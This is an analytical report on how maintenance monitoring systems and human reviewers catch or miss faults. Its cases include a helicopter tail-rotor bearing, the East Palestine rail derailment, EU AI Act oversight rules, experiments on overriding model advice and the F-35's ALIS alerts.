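The AAIB's *Leonardo AW139, G-CIMU* (2026) describes how maintenance staff at Norwich found a failing tail-rotor bearing in June 2022. They were walking around an AW139 that had just returned from the North Sea when they noticed a hole in the cover over the bearing. The bearing had almost disintegrated, and the helicopter would probably have lost tail-rotor control if it had kept flying. A bearing of almost the same design had failed on an AW169 in Leicester in 2018, and the five people on board had died.

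G-CIMU's HUMS could monitor 60 components, but not this bearing, and the operator found nothing relevant in the data. The manufacturer, Leonardo, then examined the vibration recordings and found stable trends over the last 200 flying hours. One indicator was slightly above the fleet average, which Leonardo attributed to earlier maintenance. Leonardo concluded that the gearbox's vibration sensor could not reveal this failure.

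However, the HUMS had recorded evidence of the failure in data that nobody used for monitoring. On the last day of flying, a pilot remarked that the pedals seemed strange because one was further forward than the other, so the AAIB examined the recorded pedal positions. It averaged them for each flight over periods of more than 100 seconds at 145 to 150 knots. The average stayed roughly stable over most of nearly 900 flights, but began to shift about 15 flying hours before the discovery. Wear in the bearing had changed how far the pilots had to press the pedals to get the same thrust from the tail rotor.

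The AAIB recommended that Leonardo explore tracking this trend and introduce vibration monitoring for the bearing. The pedal method looks promising because it needs no new sensor. But the investigators knew what they were looking for. They also compared G-CIMU with four healthy helicopters, which is too few to estimate how many false alarms the method would produce across a fleet.

In comments included with the findings, the Italian investigation authority, ANSV, doubted that the benefits would justify the effort. It pointed out that the AW139 fleet had flown about 4.7 million hours without an accident that might be related to this bearing, and that the operator had refitted the bearing when the manual required a new one. But at the AAIB's request, Leonardo had tested whether removing a bearing under worst-case conditions damages it. The bearing's manufacturer inspected the test bearing and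 found no damage, so the refitting does not readily explain the failure.

Evidence from other bearings is scarce. According to the AAIB, operators throw away bearings that fail an inspection because nothing requires further investigation. ANSV disagrees, saying a 2022 service bulletin already tells operators to return suspect bearings, but it acknowledges that Leonardo received only a limited number. Without those bearings, Leonardo will find it hard to identify early damage, and there will be few confirmed faults with which to train any future monitor.

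Maintenance staff had to inspect G-CIMU every day, whatever the HUMS showed. They found the damage through these inspections, so no one had to override a system to ground the helicopter.

### The CAA's trial of learned anomaly detection

Even with the improvements above, each fixed limit applies to one indicator at a time, and a damaged gearbox may produce an unusual combination of readings before any single one becomes high. The CAA (1999) published early research on better analysis of HUMS data, and later commissioned a five-year programme to make machine learning practical for everyday use. Smiths Aerospace, which later became part of GE Aviation, won the contract. According to FlightGlobal's *UK CAA awards R&D contract intended to bring significant improvements*, the CAA described the planned product as an "artificial intelligence" system that would analyse the data automatically.

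The method, called advanced anomaly detection, trains an anomaly detector on readings from many helicopters in a fleet. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) lists Gaussian mixture models among its techniques. Such a model describes normal readings as a set of overlapping clusters. If *x* is a set of indicator values, the model estimates how common that combination is:

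*p*(*x*) = *w*₁*N*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*N*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*N*ₖ(*x*)

Each *N* is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and each *w* is the share of readings that belong to it. A very low *p*(*x*) means the combination is unusual.

In a simple case with one cluster, suppose two indicators normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On one flight the first is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the second is 1.5 below. A fixed limit at three standard deviations would flag neither. But if the readings follow a normal distribution, fewer than one healthy pair in a billion would be this unusual. The system also reports which indicators contributed most to the result, so an engineer knows where to start looking.

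#### Faults hidden in the training data

Undiscovered faults in the training data can lead the model to treat damage as normal, as can retraining on parts that no workshop has opened. If a helicopter flew for months with a damaged gear, the model could form a separate cluster from its readings. The S-92A's bearing tool had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because damage already present during a bearing's first 200 readings would have raised the limit for that bearing.

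The CAA's definition of the method, which the AAIB summarises, requires steps to prevent unknown abnormalities in the training data from hiding similar ones later. One possible step is to remove small clusters that come from only one or two helicopters. However, a helicopter can also be unusual for harmless reasons, such as a sensor mounted at a slightly different angle, and removing its cluster would cause the model to flag it repeatedly. The definition also requires developers to refine the models periodically as experience with the fleet grows.

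#### The trial and its results

The developers first tested the system on old data from Bristow Helicopters' AS332L Super Pumas, including a case in which a gear in the main gearbox had a large visible crack. Bristow then used the system in service for six months, and a second trial period followed. The fleet's data went automatically from Aberdeen to a GE server in Southampton once a day, and users saw the results on a website.

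The CAA judged that the trials had "clearly demonstrated" that the system was effective and practical, and expected it to raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level. The CAA has long experience of HUMS, but its judgement is not a measurement of recall or the false-alarm rate. GE, which developed the system and later licensed it, also wrote the report on which the CAA's paper is based. In-service trials on one type of helicopter give engineers a realistic idea of their workload, but serious gearbox faults are so rare that a few months of flying will include very few, if any.

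Sensor faults accounted for some of the workload. The trial compared the new system's alerts with those of the existing HUMS, and both sets included sensor problems as well as mechanical defects. A loose accelerometer produces abnormal readings, so flagging them is correct, but an engineer still has to establish that the gearbox is sound. GE later demonstrated automated reasoning that could help identify instrumentation faults.

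#### Adoption

By December 2011 the industry body Oil & Gas UK had decided to introduce the technology on North Sea helicopters with enough service life left. AgustaWestland, now part of Leonardo, had licensed GE's system for the AW139 and was putting it into use. Eurocopter was developing its own version for the EC225 and EC175, with trials due in 2012. The CAA understood that Sikorsky had an equivalent system but knew of no plans to test it. Adoption had begun, but these plans do not show how many helicopters eventually used learned models or how well the models performed.

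A learned model might not have helped in the two tail-rotor cases. G-CIMU was an AW139, the type for which AgustaWestland had licensed the system, but no sensor monitored the bearing that failed. On G-WNSR, a simple limit had already detected the fault. With data transferred once a day, as in the trial, the result could easily have arrived after the accident, as it did from the review in Norway.

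The CAA's follow-up study of tail rotors, published in 2012, reached a similar conclusion about timing. The AAIB quotes the study's finding that learned anomaly detection can find tail-rotor defects, but that the warning is unlikely to come much earlier than the end of the last flight before the failure. The study concluded that the method would work only if the helicopter itself displayed the result after each flight.

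## East Palestine: a failing bearing and one analyst for a whole network

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. About 40 minutes earlier, a warning about an overheating axle bearing had reached a monitoring desk, but the only person on duty did not notice it. In the case of the helicopter G-WNSR, by contrast, two engineers opened the right graph but could not see the warning in it. Norfolk Southern relied on trackside hot-box detectors with fixed limits and simple trend rules, not a learned model.

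The train had 149 freight cars, including 20 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), 38 cars derailed, three tank cars broke open and caught fire, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. Nobody died, but Norfolk Southern reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, published its own findings in June 2024.

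### Three readings in 30 miles

The bearing was on the 23rd car, a covered hopper. A sound bearing typically runs 20°F to 25°F hotter than the surrounding air. During the afternoon and early evening, nine detectors measured this one at between 21°F and 44°F above the air, and none of them triggered an alert. The last of the nine was at Sebring:

| Detector | Time | Reading above air temperature | Warning sent | Miles to next detector |
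|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:47 pm | 38°F | None | 10.8 |
| Salem | 8:13 pm | 103°F | Low-priority alert to the desk | 19.2 |
| East Palestine | 8:52 pm | 253°F | Radio message to the crew, alert to the desk | – |

As the car passed Salem, a security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing. Half an hour later, another camera filmed it glowing. Norfolk Southern owned neither camera and saw the footage only after the accident.

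The crew first heard of the problem at 8:53:19, which was 34 seconds after the bearing passed the East Palestine detector. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal. The emergency brakes came on 64 seconds after the radio message, when the train came apart.

### Who received which warning

Norfolk Southern's most serious warning was an "absolute alert", for a bearing more than 200°F hotter than the air. The system radioed it to the crew automatically and also sent it to the desk.

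All other alerts were "non-critical" and went only to the desk, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. These covered bearings between 170°F and 200°F above the air temperature, bearings 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the same axle, and bearings with a suspicious trend. The crew would learn of such an alert only if the analyst, or someone the analyst had told, contacted them.

The Salem reading produced a trend alert with code 953, which meant a single jump in temperature and didn't require an inspection. Code 853, which did require one, meant that readings from several detectors showed a bearing getting hotter.

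### Why the Salem reading was too low

The NTSB's mechanical investigator, Joey Rhine, said the detector should in theory have shown a critical alarm. "We know fire burns higher than 103 degrees above ambient," he said (Salem News, *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary*, 2024).

A hot-box detector measures the infrared radiation from a small patch of the bearing's outer surface. At 32 mph, the train's speed at Salem, a bearing 10 inches across passes the sensor in about 18 thousandths of a second. Friction between the rollers and the rings produces heat that takes time to reach the surface, so the surface of a bearing that is failing quickly can be much cooler than the inside. The hottest part of the surface may also be outside the patch that the sensor scans. For example, grease burning on one side of a bearing could be clearly visible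 on camera but outside that patch.

This can happen even when the detector works properly. The Federal Railroad Administration found that Norfolk Southern had calibrated the detectors on schedule, and they worked as intended in later field tests. Calibration checks the sensor against a known temperature, but it can't show whether the patch the sensor scans is as hot as the rest of the bearing.

The low reading of 103°F at Salem also meant that any response depended on the analyst. If the reading had been above 200°F, the system would have automatically warned the crew there, with about 40 minutes to spare.

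### One person at the desk

The analyst worked a 12-hour shift from home and was responsible for alerts from the entire Norfolk Southern network. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), the analyst told investigators that there were no formal lunch or bathroom breaks, and described running to get lunch and hurrying back to the screen.

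When the 953 alert from Salem arrived, the analyst was dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains. That was the right order based on the information on the screen, because those three bearings had all measured more than 200°F above the air temperature. The Salem alert then went unnoticed. Norfolk Southern's procedures set no deadline for responding to a 953 and didn't provide for passing it to someone else if the analyst didn't respond.

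### Would closer attention have prevented it?

The train took 39 minutes to get from Salem to the East Palestine detector, so even if the analyst had needed 15 minutes for the other alerts, the crew could still have stopped well short of the town. The bearing was visibly on fire at Salem, and a crew member who walked back along the train would very probably have found it.

But noticing the alert would not have stopped the train by itself. The Los Angeles Times reports that under the railroad's rules nobody would have acted on a single elevated reading. The Federal Railroad Administration, however, says that after a 953 the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations center, but that nobody had to stop or inspect the train. A call might have prompted the crew to look back at a fire roughly 1,400 feet behind them in the dark. They might equally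 have carried on to the next detector, as the crew bound for Macon had done seven months earlier.

The analyst had discretion to decide what action, if any, an alert needed. But stopping the train would have meant going beyond the written procedure based on one moderately warm reading, without knowing about the fire.

A rough calculation shows that the procedure mattered much more than the analyst's attention. Suppose an analyst notices 80% of 953 alerts and asks for a stop after one in ten of those. Only 8% of the alerts lead to an inspection. Perfect attention would raise this to 10%, while a rule requiring a stop after every alert the analyst noticed would raise it to 80%. The percentages are invented, but the result would be similar for any railroad whose staff rarely stop a train after a single jump. Closer oversight probably would not have prevented this accident without a different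 rule.

### The readings under three kinds of rule

The Sebring, Salem and East Palestine readings can be run through an absolute limit, a limit on the rise between detectors, and a comparison with other bearings:

| Rule | Sebring | Salem | East Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | No | No | Yes |
| More than 170°F above the air | No | No | Yes |
| Up more than 50°F since the last detector | No | Yes | Yes |
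| At least 115°F hotter than its partner on the axle | No | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly |
| Far outside the spread of the whole train | No | Probably | Yes |

#### Absolute limits

The industry later lowered its limit from 200°F to 170°F, but this would have made no difference at Salem. An absolute limit would have had to be close to 100°F to stop the train there. Such a limit would also stop trains for sound bearings that were warm, perhaps because of a dragging brake. Even with the older, higher limits, nearly 40% of the bearings that railroads removed after a detector warning had no defect.

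#### A rise between detectors

Among the first nine detectors, the largest rise from one to the next was 16°F. The rise between Sebring and Salem was 65°F, so a limit of 50°F would have separated it from the earlier changes. Norfolk Southern already had a rule that caught the jump, but the rule that required an inspection, code 853, needed several high readings. The second high reading came at East Palestine, where the absolute limit triggered an alert anyway. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but here the bearing failed before anyone could act on it.

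#### Comparison with other bearings

Norfolk Southern's comparison of the bearings at the two ends of an axle could have triggered an alert at Salem only if the partner bearing had measured at least 12°F colder than the air. If the partner was a normal 20°F to 25°F warmer than the air, the two bearings differed by only about 80°F.

Comparing each bearing with the rest of the train, as Union Pacific began doing in 2002, is more sensitive. Suppose, for illustration, that the other bearings averaged 25°F above the air temperature, with a standard deviation of 8°F. The Salem reading would then be nearly ten standard deviations above average. The bearing's warmest earlier reading, 44°F, would be only 2.4 standard deviations above average, and in a train with about 1,200 bearings, around ten sound ones would be at least that warm by chance. So this method would probably have flagged the bearing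 at Salem but no earlier.

#### What the extra stops would cost

The Federal Railroad Administration does not say how many 953 alerts there were or how many came from sound bearings, so the disruption from mandatory stops at Salem's level is uncertain. The false-alarm rate has to be very low because detectors take so many readings on a train this size. The train passed 39 detectors between its origin and East Palestine. If it had 149 cars throughout, with eight bearings each, the detectors took about 46,000 bearing readings. A rule that wrongly flagged one reading in 100,000 would cause an unnecessary stop on almost every second trip of this length. At one in a million, it would cause one on about one trip in 22.

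The time lost also depends on where the bearing is. Walking beside the track at 2 mph, a conductor would need about 8 minutes to reach the 23rd car and more than 50 to reach the last one, and would then have to walk back. Other trains may have to wait meanwhile.

Still, a railroad can afford many unnecessary stops to prevent one derailment. In May 2023, another Norfolk Southern train derailed near New Castle, Pennsylvania, with no reported injuries. The company estimated the damage to equipment and track at about $6.1 million, according to the NTSB. If an unnecessary stop costs $5,000 (again an invented figure), preventing that derailment would pay for about 1,200 of them, and preventing the one in East Palestine would pay for far more.

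### Where the NTSB and the FRA differ

Both agencies concluded that the bearing overheated and failed, and that older tank cars made the consequences worse. They explain the late warning differently. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) attributes it to the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railroad's operating procedures, and the distance between detectors.

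The Federal Railroad Administration focused on the analyst's desk. It found that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident, and that the crew might have found the failing bearing if a 953 had required them to stop. It concluded that the detectors worked as designed and did not contribute.

This last conclusion is correct in a narrow sense, since none of the detectors had broken down. But a detector can meet its specification and still measure a burning bearing at only 103°F above air temperature. If railroads had concluded only that they needed more analysts and better procedures, they would have left that weakness in place. The NTSB's explanation is more useful because it treats the sensors, their spacing and the rules as parts of one system.

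The NTSB also found that venting and burning five tank cars of vinyl chloride three days later was unnecessary, and that the official in charge had decided to do it based on incomplete and misleading information from Norfolk Southern and its contractors.

### What the railroads changed

By June 2024 Norfolk Southern had two analysts on the desk and was trying to get a third, according to the Los Angeles Times. A second analyst lets the first take a break and makes it less likely that a 953 alert goes unnoticed during a busy spell, but does not affect what happens after someone has seen it.

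Soon after the accident, the large railroads also agreed on the 170°F limit and began work on the common trend rule. The magazine Trains reported at the time that each railroad analysed trends in its own way, so the same bearing could count as suspect on one railroad and not on the next. For a bearing like the one at East Palestine, the important detail of any trend rule is whether a single large jump is enough to stop the train.

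A trend rule also needs earlier readings. If a car changes railroads between two detectors, the second railroad may see a high reading without knowing that the bearing's reading an hour earlier was normal. In its advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) urged railroads to share detector data for this reason, and to combine different types of detector. Railinc's *Trending Hot Bearings Read Request Guide* (2024) describes a messaging system for sharing this data. A railroad can request earlier readings when it takes over a car, and it receives them if the car meets the alert criteria.

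In the New Castle derailment, three months after East Palestine, a detector did raise an alarm before the accident. The NTSB identified problems with the crew's performance, a detector's wiring and, again, the procedures at the desk. Faulty wiring is a more ordinary problem than the temperature inside a bearing, and routine testing can find it, but the NTSB noted that no federal regulation required such testing.

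#### How much closer spacing would have helped

Railroads have also added detectors on important routes. The bearing's temperature between Salem and East Palestine has to be estimated from only two readings. If it rose in a straight line, a detector 15 miles after Salem would have read about 220°F above air temperature. If it rose by a constant percentage per mile, the detector would have read about 208°F above. Both are above 200°F, so the crew would have had a radio warning about four miles earlier. That would have given them an extra six to nine minutes, depending on speed, which was probably enough to stop the train.

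With a detector only 10 miles after Salem, the estimates are 181°F and 164°F, one above and one below the new 170°F limit. Lowering the limit therefore helps mainly when detectors are close enough together to catch a bearing while it is still heating up.

#### What learned models could add

A learned model would have received the same low reading at Salem. It could have used the jump in temperature, the train's speed and the other bearings' temperatures to rate the case as more urgent than a 953, but simple rules could have done that too. Its advantage would have been weighing these factors together, with fewer false alarms than a low fixed limit. That would depend on the training data, and even the 151 missed bearings that Tarawneh and colleagues cite are few examples to train on.

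A model might also have detected the problem earlier, because six of the first nine readings were 38°F or higher, well above the normal range for a sound bearing. This evidence is too weak to justify stopping a train, but a model could have put the car on a list for its next workshop visit. Trackside microphones are better suited to early detection because they respond to the damage itself rather than to heat, but the Federal Railroad Administration notes that they are installed at only a few locations.

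Railroads already use image analysis more widely. According to the Association of American Railroads' *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026), automated inspection systems take thousands of images of each car, and algorithms flag possible defects for experts to review. Cameras could have helped at Salem, where an ordinary one recorded the fire that the infrared sensor underestimated. But a railroad that installed cameras to detect such fires would still have to decide whether the system should warn the crew directly or send the analyst another alert.

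### Federal rules in 2026

No federal rules covered hot-box detectors, so Norfolk Southern set its own alert limits and decided how to staff its detector desk. The Federal Railroad Administration regulates a wayside detector only if it connects to a signalling system, according to *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment* (Worrell, 2024). The agency opened 12 enforcement cases with 117 counts against the railroad and others, but it had no detector rule under which to cite a missed alert. It asked its advisory committee to propose new rules or guidance and encouraged Congress to act.

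The Minnesota legislature also ordered a study of detectors. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2025) includes an analysis of federal preemption, the principle that federal law can prevent states from making their own rules.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Railway Safety Act of 2026. It would require hot-box detectors every 15 miles on average, compared with about 25 at present, according to *US Senators revive rail safety bill after toxic derailment* (2026). The gaps from Sebring to Salem and from Salem to East Palestine total 30 miles, so detectors on that stretch already averaged exactly 15 miles apart. A maximum distance between neighbouring detectors would deal better with a bearing that fails within a single long gap.

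President Trump endorsed the measure, and in May 2026 the House transportation committee included it in a larger transport funding bill. The committee passed that bill 54 to 11, according to *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle* in The MAHA Report, an advocacy newsletter that supports the measure. The committee's version would require the large railroads to install better detection technology and more sensors near populated areas.

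The railroads' trade association opposes the measure. Its president, Ian Jefferies, argues in FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* that the package contains expensive mandates with "no proven safety benefit", and that 2025 was the industry's safest year by several measures. A fixed requirement could tie railroads to hot-box detectors when other sensors would find damage earlier. But a good year overall does not show that the remaining gaps between detectors are safe. Sam Graves, the committee's chairman, objected to a separate requirement for two-person crews because there had been three people in the cab at East Palestine. That is a fair point about crew size, but it also shows that a crew can do little when the first warning comes a minute before the derailment.

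The bill's prospects in the Senate are uncertain. On 23 July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's public works committee, said she was leaning against attaching the rail measure to any temporary extension of the existing transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*). The detector requirements were still only a proposal at that point, three and a half years after the accident.

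## Experiments and fleet records: do people correct wrong advice?

The analyst on duty before the East Palestine derailment was responsible for every alert on the network, but had little time for each one and no rule that required a stop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent human oversight that exists only on paper. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke prints, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

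- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two are hard to apply to a maintenance model. If a bearing model is stopped, the trains keep running with nobody measuring their bearings. A safe state would have to mean a return to the old inspection intervals, which is possible only if the operator still has inspectors. Overriding an output also requires someone to look at it, and nobody reviews the 989,906 "normal" scores in the earlier bearing example.

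The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. A provider that advertises fewer inspections could reasonably foresee that an operator might rely on the model instead of inspecting.

Article 14 doesn't define "effectively". A provider could supply a clear display, a manual and a training course without testing whether people notice wrong advice. Article 15 requires a declared level of accuracy for the system, but not for the system and its users together. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify them. The Act doesn't require this for maintenance models, but the operator of the helicopter G-WNSR adopted a two-person check after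 the helicopter's accident. Like the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, Article 14 applies directly to the cable-car and road-tunnel examples but not to trains and aircraft.

### Measuring whether an override is any good

Measuring effective override requires two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong advice that people overrule, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of right advice that they overrule. Neither is enough alone, because someone who rejects all advice has a perfect correction rate and someone who accepts all advice has a wrongful rejection rate of zero.

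Suppose a model gives right advice in a share *a* of cases, and its reviewers have a correction rate *c* and a wrongful rejection rate *w*. After review, the share of right decisions is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review therefore improves on the model only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. If the model is right 95% of the time (*a*) and reviewers correct 80% of its errors (*c*), they must wrongly reject less than 4.2% of its right advice (*w*). If the model is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.8%. Review can easily make an accurate model's results worse, although the formula counts all errors as equal and a missed fault is usually more serious than a false alarm.

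A single correction rate can also hide the most dangerous errors. In the bearing example, the model raised 9,999 false alarms, flagged 95 faulty bearings and missed 5. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the real ones. The workshop then opens about 585 bearings instead of 10,094, and about one in seven of them is faulty instead of one in 106. The reviewers have corrected 95% of the model's wrong advice, but they have caught none of the missed faults and dismissed nine or ten real alarms. An operator should report the correction rate separately for false alarms and missed faults.

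A smaller example shows how much it matters to keep an independent inspection. Suppose there are 100 faulty parts and the model has 90% recall. Reviewers dismiss 10% of the true alerts, and a routine inspection catches half of the remaining faults.

| Arrangement | Faults found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with action on every alert | 90 |
| Model with reviewed alerts | 81 |
| Model with action on every alert, plus routine inspection | 95 |
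| Model with reviewed alerts, plus routine inspection | About 90 |

Reviewing alerts can never raise the number above 90, because reviewers don't see the ten parts that the model missed. Training them to make no mistakes would only bring the second arrangement from 81 back to 90. Review can still be worth having, since it saves the workshop from opening thousands of sound parts, but an operator that lists it as protection against missed faults is mistaken.

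### Technicians and data analysts

The research closest to a maintenance workshop describes how people work with the advice more than how often they correct it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) presents case studies of predictive maintenance. In one, researchers examined how service technicians and data analysts worked together at a company that already used AI to detect outliers.

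That division of labour makes override harder than the formula implies. An analyst sees the score and its history but not the machine. A technician sees the machine, and may know that someone replaced its pump last week, but often can't change a threshold or tell why the score rose. Neither has everything needed to recognise wrong advice. According to the study, organisational questions tend to get less attention when companies concentrate on what the AI can do. The study is a set of cases, however, and doesn't provide the two rates.

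None of the experiments described below used qualified transport maintainers to judge real faults in vehicles. Such an experiment would be difficult to run because licensed engineers are expensive to take off shift, real faults are rare, and researchers cannot safely leave a cracked gear in a helicopter to see whether an engineer spots it. Researchers could use recordings of past failures, but engineers who know they are being tested will look harder than they would at the end of a long evening shift.

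### Factory workers with and without an explanation

The most closely related controlled experiment took place in a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked factory workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. For comparison, each worker saw a picture of a faultless board. They also saw a quality score from 0 to 100 from a learned model, where a score under 90 meant a defect was more likely. The researchers told the workers that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

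Some workers, chosen at random, received both the score and a heatmap that marked where on the board the model had found something unusual. The scores were identical for everyone, so any difference in results came from the heatmap. In a separate experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of them with a lung lesion, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

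| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: wrong advice corrected | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory: right advice wrongly rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Factory: defects found (model alone: 92.9%) | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Radiology: wrong advice corrected | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiology: right advice wrongly rejected | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Radiology: lesions found (model alone: 71.4%) | 90.4% | 90.4% |

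In the factory, the explanation improved both rates. Workers took about five seconds per image in both groups, so the improvement cost no time.

Judging from its published accuracy, the model was wrong about five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers who saw only the score made about 13 wrong decisions each, considerably more than the model would have made without them. They corrected most of its five errors but rejected its correct advice about a dozen times. Workers with heatmaps made about three errors each, fewer than the model.

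With heatmaps, the workers found about the same share of defects as the model alone (93.0% against 92.9%). They caught nearly all the defects it had missed, but approved about 7% of the defective boards it had correctly flagged. Workers who saw only a score approved between 17% and 19% of such boards. The earlier example's assumption that reviewers dismiss 10% of true alerts is therefore within a realistic range, at least for a task like this one.

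These workers could recover missed defects only because they looked at every board, including those the model had passed. A workshop that receives only alerts has no chance to catch the defects the model misses. The experiment is therefore more like a railway that keeps its regular inspections and gives inspectors the model's findings than one that sends inspectors only to places the model flags.

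### Why the radiologists gained less

The heatmap helped the radiologists only by reducing false alarms. They rejected less of the correct advice, so they wrongly flagged about 23% of the healthy X-rays instead of 32%. They also corrected slightly less of the wrong advice, but Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for this difference, and it may be due to chance. There is no sign here that an explanation made experts better at catching the model's mistakes. It made them agree with the model more often, which helps when the model is right.

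The two groups may have differed because the factory workers could check the explanation more easily. When a heatmap marks one corner of a board, a worker can compare that corner with the picture of a faultless board and see within seconds whether a component is missing. A radiologist shown a heatmap that marks a faint shadow still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion, and has no lesion-free picture of the same patient's lungs for comparison.

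Maintenance advice can resemble either task. If the advice is "Grease leaking from the left bearing of the third axle", a technician can check for grease there. A statement that high-frequency vibration contributed 60% to an anomaly score explains how the model calculated the score, but a technician standing beside a sealed bearing can't do much with it. An explanation is more likely to support a good override if it names something a person can examine.

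#### How far the results carry

Senoner and colleagues ran a careful experiment in which real workers did a copy of their real job, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. The factory sample was small, with 56 people from one shift. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board, leaving 48. The main result held when those eight were included. But an operator needs to know about such people, because running out of time and approving everything are ways that oversight fails.

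The correction rates also rest on only five different errors, which every worker saw. The published percentages fit 126 corrections out of 130 with heatmaps and 95 out of 110 without, but these totals count different workers judging the same five boards. If one of the five had been much harder to judge, the correction rates could have been quite different.

The experiments put people under time pressure but didn't vary it. Workers had about ten seconds per board and radiologists about 40 seconds per X-ray, so the experiments can't show how much worse people would be at correcting a model if they had half the time or three other alerts on the screen.

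The two experiments also had no group that worked without a model. They compare two ways of presenting advice, and can't show whether the factory workers would have done better with only the picture of the faultless board. They therefore can't measure over-reliance in the strict sense used in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), which says that people over-rely on advice if they trust it when they would have decided better on their own.

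Defects were also far more common than in ordinary work, appearing in 14% of the images. People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Serious defects in well-maintained axles are much rarer than one in a hundred.

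### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Aviation psychologists have known since the 1990s that people may follow an automated aid blindly. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that students in a simulated flight task did worse at monitoring with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid than without one. They missed events when the aid didn't prompt them, and followed its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

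The counterparts in maintenance are leaving an unflagged bearing unexamined and postponing a job that the oil sample suggests is urgent.

People also learn to ignore systems that are often wrong. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were real. This can make sense when each response interrupts other work, but it is a poor policy for rare and dangerous faults. Staff who treated the earlier bearing alerts this way would respond to about 1% of them, so they would miss almost all the real faults despite the model's 95% recall.

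The warning about automation bias that Article 14 requires may make technicians more sceptical and so raise their correction rate, but it may also lead them to reject more true alerts. Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the advice and gives technicians less reason to ignore it.

The same technician can show both tendencies, dismissing a model's alerts because most are false but treating the absence of an alert as proof that a component is sound. This is the worst combination for an operator, because the technician may miss faults whether or not the model detects them.

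### The F-35: flying aircraft that the computer would ground

The fullest public account of maintainers overriding a system comes from the F-35 fighter, whose squadrons have done so routinely. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the aircraft's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). ALIS is a network of more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training.

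In GAO's account, the ALIS signals that squadrons most often overrode came from a simple check of parts records, although Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* calls ALIS an AI system. Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that shows, among other things, how much life the part has left. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft is cleared to fly only if ALIS holds a complete set of these records. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground. The check uses no learned model, but the people who receive the signal must decide whether to follow or override it, as they would if it came from one.

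At all five bases that GAO visited, staff said that records were frequently wrong or missing, often for parts they knew were correctly installed and safe. One base reported between 0 and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. At five minutes each, 400 would take 33 hours to examine. Leaders at that base commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 inaccurate or missing records. The problem often began before a part reached the squadron. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018 arrived without records.

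This kind of override keeps a flagged vehicle in service, and in most of these cases it was probably right. The maintainers had good independent evidence, because they had fitted the part themselves and could inspect it. But an inspection shows whether a part is correctly installed, and seldom how many flying hours it has left. For a part with a limited life, a missing record is itself a safety problem unless someone has the same information elsewhere.

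Staff at all five bases therefore tracked information outside ALIS that the system should have captured automatically. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three to five people. Some of this information was in spreadsheets, where staff at one base worried they could overlook something critical. Users also feared that squadrons that kept dismissing false alerts would one day dismiss a real one.

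#### What it cost to obey

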